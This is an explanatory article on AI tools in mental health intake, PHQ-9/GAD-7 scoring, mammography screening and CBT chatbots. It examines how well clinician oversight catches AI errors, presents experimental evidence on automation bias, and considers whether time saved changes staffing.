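# AI tools in clinical intake, screening and therapy: human oversight and effects on staffing

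## What intake, screening and structured therapy involve, and where clinicians check the AI

Health services use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing number of tasks that clinicians used to do. Software collects patients' symptoms and histories before a first appointment, sorts patients by urgency, looks for signs of disease on screening images, scores questionnaires, and leads people through exercises from psychological therapy. In many of these uses, a clinician still checks the output or makes the final decision. People disagree about how much safety that check provides and what happens to clinicians' jobs when software does the first part of the work.

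Intake is when a service first collects information about a patient's symptoms, history and risks. It usually leads straight into triage, the decision about who must see the patient and how urgently. Screening means testing people for a condition they have not been diagnosed with. Structured therapy exercises are set tasks, mostly from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

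### Intake and triage

Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and care provider, used to staff its mental health triage in Northern California with licensed therapists. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026), which represents Kaiser's therapists, described the job in a complaint to regulators. A triage clinician typically spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with a new patient, took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. That could be the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, a routine one within 10 business days, or a specialist service such as addiction medicine. The clinician could also notice things the patient did not report, such as an odd tone of voice or pace of speech. The union said new triage therapists generally needed a year to become fully competent. The union is in a contract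 dispute with Kaiser and has an interest in presenting the job as skilled, but the tasks it lists are close to those English guidance asks clinicians to perform.

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018, since updated) gives guidance for England's public service for anxiety and depression. A trained clinician assesses every patient, asking about the history of the problem, what keeps it going (avoidance, debt, domestic violence, drinking), risk, and the patient's goals. The clinician then records a "problem descriptor", a diagnostic code that guides the choice of treatment. If the clinician records a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder as having "mixed anxiety and depression", that patient may never get trauma-focused therapy.

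The AI tools at this stage are mostly what the NHS calls digital front doors, which are web forms or chatbots that people can use at any hour to refer themselves. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, has assessed two of them, Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant. Both gather symptoms and risk information and can pass it to the patient's electronic record. A clinician still carries out a full assessment and makes the judgement, and NHS England tells services not to assign a problem descriptor before then. But some of the experts NICE consulted worried that the algorithms might present information selectively, in which case a clinician who starts from the summary wouldn't know what had been left out.

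Kaiser's "e-visit" tool seems to make referral decisions without a clinician. According to the union, patients answer 15 multiple-choice questions and receive a referral within seconds, with no sign that a clinician has looked at the answers. Kaiser told reporters that licensed professionals still make clinical decisions, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

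### Scoring the PHQ-9 and GAD-7

Much automated intake in mental health relies on two short questionnaires, the nine-item PHQ-9 for depression and the seven-item GAD-7 for anxiety. Patients report how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). Total scores range from 0 to 27 on the PHQ-9 and from 0 to 21 on the GAD-7. The scoring manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, divides the totals into bands at fixed cut points.

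| Severity | PHQ-9 total | GAD-7 total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | (no such band) |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

A score of 10 or more on either questionnaire is the usual threshold for further assessment. In England, NHS Talking Therapies counts a patient as a clinical case at 10 or more on the PHQ-9 but at 8 or more on the GAD-7, so a GAD-7 score of 9 counts as a case there even though the table labels it "mild".

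In one of the manual's worked examples, a 43-year-old woman with fatigue scores 1 on three items, 2 on two and 3 on three, for a total of 16, or moderately severe. A computer can calculate that score, but before diagnosing major depressive disorder, her physician must rule out a past manic episode, normal bereavement, and a physical illness or drug that could explain the symptoms. Totals can also be misleadingly low. NHS England warns that many people with disabling social anxiety score below the GAD-7 threshold.

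The ninth item of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, needs separate handling. Someone who has such thoughts nearly every day and denies every other symptom scores 3, which falls in the minimal band, so a tool that uses only the total would miss that answer. According to the manual, a final decision about the risk of self-harm requires a clinical interview. NHS England tells clinicians not to base decisions on standard risk questions alone. It notes that of people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, four in five were rated "low risk" at their last contact.

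Some tools leave out the question about self-harm. The PHQ-8, an eight-item version of the PHQ-9, does so and is used mainly for research on conditions other than depression. The union says Kaiser's e-visit uses the same eight questions. The e-visit's opening page instead tells people with thoughts of harming themselves to phone their local clinic, which relies on patients to decide whether they need to call before the questionnaire starts.

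### Reading a mammogram

In England, two people must read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a practice called double reading. Many readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in imaging, but the screening programme's image-reading guidance, *Breast screening*, allows both to be advanced radiographic practitioners (radiographers with extra training). Under the NHS's *Arbitration guidance*, when the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman or return her to routine screening. The European Commission also describes a version in which the two original readers discuss the case until they agree.

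A recall after breast screening is serious for the woman. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* lists the next steps as more imaging, a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy.

AI software for mammography learns from large numbers of past images whose outcomes are known. It typically scores how suspicious each new examination looks and marks the areas that raised the score. A screening programme can replace one of the two human readers with the software, use the score to decide whether one or two people read each image, or show the marks to a reader as an aid. In all three designs, a person still decides whether to recall the patient. Some proposals would clear the lowest-scoring images without any human reading.

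Screening programmes measure accuracy by sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 have cancer. The first reader flags 50 women, 8 with cancer and 42 without. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other 2 are missed cases. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 948 of 990, or about 96%. The other 42 are false alarms.

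Now suppose there is a second reader who is as good as the first but makes different mistakes. The two agree on 7 of the cancers and 12 of the false alarms, and those 19 women are recalled without arbitration. Each reader also flags 1 cancer and 30 healthy women whom the other passed, so 62 cases go to arbitration. If the arbitrator recalls both women with cancer and 15 of the 60 healthy women, the programme finds 9 cancers with 27 false alarms, which raises sensitivity to 90% and specificity to about 97%. If the arbitrator instead dismisses both cancers, sensitivity drops to 70%, which is worse than one reader alone. The value of a second reader, human or AI, therefore depends heavily on how the arbitrator resolves disagreements.

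A stricter screening threshold usually raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, because it clears more healthy people but misses more sick ones. *Psychological symptoms and related risk factors among healthcare workers and medical students*, a Japanese survey, cites validation figures showing that raising the PHQ-9 cut point from 10 to 15 lowers sensitivity from around 90% to just under 70% and raises specificity above 90%. Both measures also depend on how researchers establish who has the condition. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* notes that the PHQ-9 appears less sensitive when checked against some types of diagnostic interview than against others.

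### Guiding a thought record

A thought record is a common CBT exercise for examining an upsetting thought. The NHS's *Thought record* has seven prompts: the situation, the feelings it caused, the unhelpful thoughts, the evidence for them, the evidence against them, a more realistic alternative, and the feelings afterwards. In the sample entry, someone forgets an errand and thinks "I never get anything right". As evidence against the thought, they write that they remembered everything else they had to do, and by the end they feel calmer.

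People can do this alone with pen and paper. East London NHS Foundation Trust's workbook *Cognitive Restructuring* (2022) teaches a similar technique in three steps and is meant for use alone or with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, the NHS's name for staff trained to deliver brief, guided treatments. Another workbook, *Unhelpful Thoughts*, is meant for use with support from a trained professional. Practitioners mostly contribute outside the worksheet. They match the exercise to the patient's problem, help when someone gets stuck on a prompt, go over questionnaire scores at each session, and arrange more intensive therapy if the patient isn't improving.

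An AI version of a therapy worksheet is usually a chatbot that gives the prompts one at a time and responds to what the person writes, for instance by suggesting evidence they may have overlooked. When a service uses the chatbot alongside staff, a practitioner can still choose the treatment, track the person's scores and act on any mention of suicide. In an app that people download themselves, these tasks may fall to the user or the software. Claims that AI "replaces a therapist" in this work therefore need checking, because a chatbot that replaces a paper worksheet changes much less than one that replaces the practitioner.

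### Rules, classifiers and language models

The tools used for intake, screening and therapy work in different ways. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as adding the item scores and offering therapy if the total is 10 or more. The same answers always produce the same result, and a clinician can inspect the rule. A trained classifier learns patterns from examples with known answers, such as mammograms from women who did or did not turn out to have cancer, and uses them to sort new cases. Clinicians cannot inspect its rule directly, so developers have to measure its sensitivity and specificity on cases that were not used to train it. A language model, the technology behind current chatbots, produces text in reply to text. It can ask follow-up questions that its designers did not write, but it can also produce wrong or harmful statements they did not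 foresee, so testing it requires examining whole conversations.

A single chatbot might use a language model to generate replies, a classifier to detect signs of suicide risk, and a fixed rule to score the PHQ-9.

The differences matter in disputes because people use "AI" for any of the three. Kaiser says its e-visit tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients", but CalMatters could not get details of the technology behind it. Rule-based scoring would be enough to produce the behaviour the union describes. California's statute on how health plans decide what care to cover defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and whether adding up 15 answers counts as inferring is debatable. The same statute, which the union quotes, also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so under that provision the label may matter less than Kaiser's statement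 implies. The label hardly matters to patients, because being sent to the wrong place does them the same harm whether a crude rule or a sophisticated model caused it.

### Forms of oversight

Clinicians can check these tools at several points. From the most human involvement to the least, the main arrangements are:

- Live supervision. A clinician watches the AI's exchange with the patient and can stop it. This saves little staff time if each conversation needs its own supervisor. NHS England sets a similar condition for human assistants, who may not carry out triage, assessment or treatment unless a qualified clinician is present and leading.

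- Review before release. The AI prepares a history, a proposed diagnosis or a reply, and nothing reaches the patient until a clinician approves it. Researchers call this asynchronous oversight when it happens after the conversation. Kaiser's own public account of e-visits fits here: CalMatters quotes a company post saying that a professional reviews the answers and that the patient hears back within four hours. If the union is right that referrals appear in seconds, the mental health e-visit works without any such review.

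- AI as one of two readers. A person and the software each judge every case, and people settle the disagreements. In the example above, two human readers and an arbitrator make 2,062 readings for 1,000 women. With AI as the second reader, people make 1,062, or more if the software disagrees with its partner more often than a colleague would.

- Exception review. A clinician sees only the cases that the AI flags. Any case that the AI wrongly clears gets no human look, so safety rests on the tool's sensitivity. NHS England asks for the reverse when supervisors oversee human therapists: over several weeks they should go through every current case, including the ones that seem to be going well.

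- Later audit of samples. Clinicians check a portion of finished cases after patients have had their results. An audit can expose a recurring fault, but too late for the patients already affected, and it is weak against rare errors. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

- No oversight. The patient acts on the output alone. There may still be a way out to a human, such as the phone number that Kaiser says it displays on every e-visit screen, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, but the patient has to realise that they need it.

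A service can combine these, for instance by having a clinician review every case flagged for risk and auditing a sample of the rest.

Saving minutes on each case may not lead to a smaller staff, and having a clinician check the AI's work doesn't guarantee that errors get caught. Automation bias and deskilling can both weaken that check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to another answer. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after a period of working with a tool.

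## What theory predicts about human checking and saved time

A clinician who checks an AI tool's work can catch cases that the tool missed. The number caught depends on the clinician's accuracy on those particular cases, which may be much lower than the clinician's average accuracy.

### The combined miss rate

Suppose a service follows up anyone whom either the AI or the checker flags. It then overlooks a sick person only when both miss the case, so:

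> Combined miss rate = the AI's miss rate × the checker's miss rate on the cases the AI missed

The checker's ordinary miss rate can replace the last term only if the checker and the AI make errors independently, meaning that the cases the AI misses are no harder for the checker than other cases.

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have the condition. It flags 54 of the 60 and misses 6. It also flags 994 of the 9,940 healthy people. The number of sick people who remain undetected depends on who looks at what:

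| Check | Share of the AI's misses that the checker also misses | People still missed | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reviews everyone and judges independently | 50% | 3 | 5% |
| Checker reviews everyone but mostly defers to the AI | 90% | 5.4 | 9% |
| Exception review (flagged cases only) | 100% | 6 | 10% |

Under exception review, the checker can't recover any of the 6 missed cases. The checker also faces about 18 false alarms for each true case and may start to dismiss real ones. If the checker wrongly dismisses 3 of the 54 true cases that were flagged, the total missed rises to 9, compared with 6 if every flag is followed up. Exception review does remove false alarms and cuts the number of cases to review from 10,000 to 1,048.

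Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out a fuller formula for mammography software that marks suspicious areas for a reader. The reader makes the final decision, and so can also miss a cancer that the software marked. The overall miss rate is therefore a weighted average of the reader's miss rate on marked cancers and on unmarked ones. They illustrated it with invented figures of a realistic size:

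| | Easy cancers (90% of cases) | Difficult cancers (10% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a marked cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses an unmarked cancer | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. The software fails on about 10% of cancers, as in the example above, and the reader misses 46% of those, compared with 16% of the cancers the software marked. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers by 90% lowers the overall miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even perfect software would leave it at 16.6% unless the readers also improved. A developer's claim of better average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many more cancers a service will find.

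Errors can overlap even when the checker never sees the AI's answer, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2021, gave doctors written cases, half of them with a list of possible diagnoses from an AI. Doctors without the list correctly diagnosed 72.7% of the cases where the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis, but only 38.6% of the cases where it didn't.

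*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how much this overlap can matter. If one reader is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on as many as 5% when the first reader also makes all of the second's errors. The rate at which both are wrong can therefore differ tenfold even when each reader's accuracy stays the same. The paper's readers are AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to a clinician and a model.

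### Why checkers defer and lose vigilance

Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before it reached clinics. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation works. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer decides better than the operator can, because the operator then has no good basis for rejecting its decisions.

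Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge also wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit may not apply to clinicians, since going through a list of cases is a different job from watching a dial, but errors are rare in both. In the example, 1 person in 167 has the condition, but among the 8,952 people the AI cleared, it is about 1 in 1,500. A checker who approved all of them without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. They might also see little sign that anything was wrong, since a missed illness can take months to be discovered. Some deference to a tool that is nearly always right is reasonable, which makes it hard to train checkers out of it.

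Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The review also covered automation bias, which leads people to miss problems when the system gives no alert or to follow its advice when it is wrong. This bias affected both individuals and teams, and training or instructions could not prevent it. These findings suggest that a clinician who checks AI summaries between appointments, with messages coming in, is likely to miss errors.

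Bainbridge also expected skills to fade. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn to diagnose faults by practising and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant had previously run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack the skills the plant still relied on. The same could happen in medicine if today's checkers learned to read images or take histories without AI but their successors do not. Automation also tends to take the easy cases, which leaves people with harder work and less practice.

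### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that ineffective oversight can itself do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that most research shows people can't do what the policies ask of them. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and often make decisions worse when they override it. Explaining how the algorithm works doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong advice more.

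According to Green, the policies then make flawed tools look acceptable. One example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, but judges' discretion was unlikely to correct either. The policies also shift blame from the agency leaders who choose the tool and design the process to the front-line worker who signs off on a decision. Green would require agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

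Most of Green's examples come from courts, policing and welfare, and there are exceptions even there. Staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. So the survey doesn't settle how well clinicians check results. But the point about rules applies to health care too. A service could follow the rule "a clinician reviews every result" without knowing whether its checker leaves 3 people undetected or 5.4.

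A weak human check isn't enough reason to reject a tool. Strigini and colleagues noted that human readers may miss well over 10% of cancers in mammography. If so, the AI and a checker who tends to defer to it, which together miss 9%, could still miss fewer cancers than a reader working alone. A service that can't show its check works should judge the tool as if it were operating almost unsupervised, and some tools may still be good enough to use.

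### Ways to make the check more effective

One response is to pair people with software that makes different mistakes from theirs. Zöller and colleagues, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on written cases. The mixed groups did better than physicians or models alone, because a physician often supplied the right diagnosis when the models missed it.

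That benefit depends on the clinician forming a separate opinion. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. The AI should also answer before seeing the clinician's answer. They cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first.

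Amoei and colleagues also want each hospital to test for shared errors before it adopts a tool. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases but in 20% of those the model gets wrong. They suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, and require the estimate to be precise enough to rule that out. Hospitals may struggle to run a large enough audit. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

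Judging a case before seeing the AI's output also uses up most of the time the AI might have saved. Strigini and colleagues described the same trade-off for mammograms. A reader who studies the films before looking at the software's marks is better protected from bias, but looking at both together is faster.

Selective referral is meant to save time by sending clinicians the cases on which the AI is least confident. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a system called CoDoC to decide when to defer to a clinician. AI Singapore's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2024) describes it as an add-on that requires no changes to the underlying AI. In the screening example, suppose that 4 of the 6 missed cases are among the tenth of cleared cases with the lowest AI confidence. A clinician who reviews those 895 cases and catches half of the missed ones finds 2 people. Reviewing all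 8,952 at the same catch rate would find 3 but take ten times the work. True cases are also more common in the referred group, at about 1 in 220, which may make it easier to stay alert. But clinicians don't see the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong, so the method depends on how well the AI estimates its own uncertainty.

A service can also plant test cases with known answers among the real ones. If it adds 90 cases that the AI appears to have wrongly cleared, the checker's workload rises by 1% and the share of true cases in the pile rises to about 1 in 94. The service also learns whether the checker is doing useful work (catching 45 of the 90, for example) or mostly approving what the AI decided (catching only 9), which it could hardly learn from 6 real misses.

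Bainbridge advised against a version of this idea, because operators who see artificially frequent computer failures will stop trusting the system. Telling staff afterwards which cases were planted might limit the loss of trust, but a checker who learns to recognise planted cases will do well on the test without getting better at checking real patients. An alternative is to hand the whole task back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift to maintain skills. In a clinic, staff would do some intakes or read some images without the AI, and would lose the time it would have saved on them.

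### Whether saved minutes become appointments

When NICE assessed digital front doors, NHS England objected that saving about 12 minutes per assessment would not give a clinician enough time to fit another one into the working day. NICE published the objection in its *Draft Guidance Themed Comments*. Limbic, which makes one of the tools, puts the saving at 12.7 minutes, based on its own published study.

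Services told NHS England that they set aside 1.5 to 2 hours of a clinician's time for each assessment, including letters, referrals and discussion with a supervisor. If each assessment takes 105 minutes, the midpoint of that range, a clinician would have to do at least eight in a day to save enough time for another. Eight assessments would take 14 hours, which is longer than the 7.5-hour working day.

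The calculation is correct for a 105-minute slot, but it depends on the length of the slot. A 7.5-hour day has 450 minutes:

| Original slot | Assessments per day before | Assessments per day if each slot is 12.7 minutes shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 105 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| 120 minutes | 3 | 4 |

A service with two-hour slots, which are within NHS England's range, could fit in a fourth assessment. With 105-minute slots, a fifth would overrun the day by less than 12 minutes, but it would fit if the saving were 15 minutes instead of 12.7.

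The objection also overlooks that time saved on one day can be used on another. A clinician who did only assessments for a five-day week would have 2,250 minutes, enough for 21 assessments at 105 minutes each or 24 at 92.3 minutes, a gain of three patients a week. The clinician could see five patients a day for four days, leave about 12 minutes of paperwork each day, and finish it on the fifth day, which would have only four patients. Someone who spends most of the week on treatment and does eight assessments would save just over 100 minutes, enough for one more, so NHS England's figure of eight assessments is sound even if they are spread across the week.

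The possible effect on staffing is modest. A saving of 12.7 minutes is 12% of a 105-minute slot, so work that now takes ten full-time assessors would take just under nine. That is an upper limit for this task, and the time spent on treatment would not change.

NHS England also argued that services shouldn't want shorter assessments. It preferred clinicians to use the saved time to identify the problem more accurately and engage the patient, since 10% to 20% of people offered treatment don't take it up. Time used this way can't also go to extra assessments; one comment read "you can't have both". NICE rewrote the passage to emphasise better conversations, and dropped extra assessments from the outcomes for future studies to measure.

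Another comment asked NICE to count clinicians' time from referral to discharge. Some patients need a second assessment, perhaps because the first treatment failed, and a more senior and expensive therapist may do it. If misleading AI summaries caused 12 more patients in every 100 to need another 105-minute assessment, the extra time would cancel the entire saving. If better information led to 5 fewer patients in 100 needing one, the saving would grow by about 5 minutes per patient.

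For saved minutes to become appointments, the service has to shorten the slots it books. An average saving may not be enough to do that safely if some assessments still run long, or if many patients refer themselves by phone and never use the tool. Clinicians need to be able to move work between days, or the service needs to pool bookings across a team. The time saved also has to exceed the time clinicians spend reading and checking the AI's summary. Without more therapists, extra assessments would mainly lengthen the wait for treatment, and NHS England now judges access by how many people go on to have a course of treatment. A service can cut a post only if the savings in one place add up to a whole job and managers choose to cut staff instead of seeing more patients.

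Time saved on reading images is easier to use, because each reading is short and no patient is waiting in the room. A reader who finishes early can start on the next batch. The largest saving comes from dropping human review of the cases the AI cleared, which would remove 8,952 readings in the screening example. The weaker the human check had been, the fewer detected cases a service would lose by removing it. A service with independent checkers would lose 3 cases, or about one for every 3,000 readings removed, while one whose checkers mostly defer to the AI would lose 0.6 of a case, or about one for every 15,000.

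## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers measure how often clinicians catch an AI tool's mistakes by giving them output with known errors. Some researchers plant the errors, and others use mistakes that a real tool made. A tool's own mistakes tend to occur in cases that are also hard for people, while planted errors can occur in easy cases.

### Mammogram readers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

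| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the drop may overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion.

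*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, did measure unaided reading. Ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged a set of mammograms without AI, then came back six weeks later and used a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them out of 100. The errors were ones the tool actually made. The final set had 60 cases, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on the full results from July 2026. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

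Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers' miss rate for these cancers, the second term in the formula for the combined miss rate, therefore rose from 29% to 61%. In the earlier example of a tool that misses 6 of 60 sick people, that would leave nearly 4 people undetected instead of fewer than 2.

The readers coped better with the tool's false alarms. Among the cancer-free cases that the tool marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. In one of these cases, the tool showed three marks scored 35 or lower, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six of ten to two. The low scores may have reassured them, but the AI round always came last, so they may also have read differently for other reasons.

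Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed. They made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. That difference seems too small to explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided against a recall because the tool had not marked it.

Radiologists deferred less in a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, where they followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

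### Physicians and nurses given wrong advice

Written advice from a language model can mislead physicians too, even those trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The other half received error-free recommendations.

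Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

If these scores average all six cases and the errors did not lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares flawed advice with perfect advice, which no real tool provides.

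Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel but did not verify their qualifications. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and had to accept or reject each recommendation. The recommendations were deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about 84% of the correct ones. The true acceptance rates may be slightly higher because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

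After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost points for their decision, so they had plenty of evidence that this AI was wrong about half the time. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A service that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool could therefore misjudge how many errors they let through.

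Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to everyday work, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before they are sent. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, and all but one of the doctors missed at least one error, Medical Economics reported. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. These figures don't show whether doctors would have made more or fewer errors writing the replies themselves.

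### Autism assessments

Few of these experiments have involved therapists or psychiatrists. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, illustrates the danger of automation bias with a trial of physicians. In the nearest experiment, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 paediatric clinicians, about half of them still in training, to assess four children each for autism from real, anonymised records. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested whether the child met the criteria. The researchers deliberately included two cases that the software got wrong.

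When the software was right, trainees judged 69% of cases correctly and fully trained clinicians 56%. When it was wrong, trainees judged none correctly and trained clinicians 67%, but the published percentages imply that these figures rest on only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

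The participants' confidence stayed high whether the software was right or wrong, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to choose which cases to recheck.

The finding about trainees would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the results for inexperienced radiologists. It also matters for staffing, because a service might use AI to move assessments from senior clinicians to junior ones, who cost less but seem least likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

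### Omissions and false statements

Some of NICE's experts were worried about errors of omission. A clinician can check a false statement in an AI summary against the record or ask the patient about it, but an omission leaves no statement to check.

The Nottingham experiment made the most direct comparison, although it concerned marks on images. Readers missed many more of the cancers that the tool failed to mark than they had without AI. When the tool marked healthy tissue, they dismissed more of the false alarms. Chen, who led the study, and colleagues suggested that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They added that this shouldn't increase the number of marks, because reading took a median of 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none.

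Researchers have better evidence on how often AI-written summaries contain each kind of error than on how often clinicians notice it. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 25 had omissions and 2 contained invented information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records and also reported missing information more often than invented facts. The true gap between omissions and inventions may be wider, because the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

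*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of tools that write up consultations, found that the information most often left out included psychosocial context, such as stress and social history, and symptoms that patients had reported. Much of a mental health assessment consists of this kind of information. A therapist who carries out a full assessment may still hear it from the patient, but one who uses the AI summary to shorten the conversation may not.

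Some false statements are also hard to spot. One of the chart summaries changed the description of a patient's heart valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe". A clinician would need to open the original record to find the error, because either word would make sense in the sentence.

### Experiments in which AI help improved decisions

In most of the experiments above, an unusually high share of the AI's advice was wrong. When researchers let the AI answer normally, clinicians often did better with it than without it.

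The first well-known trial with a language model found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians with access evidently didn't benefit from good advice, which is the opposite problem to automation bias.

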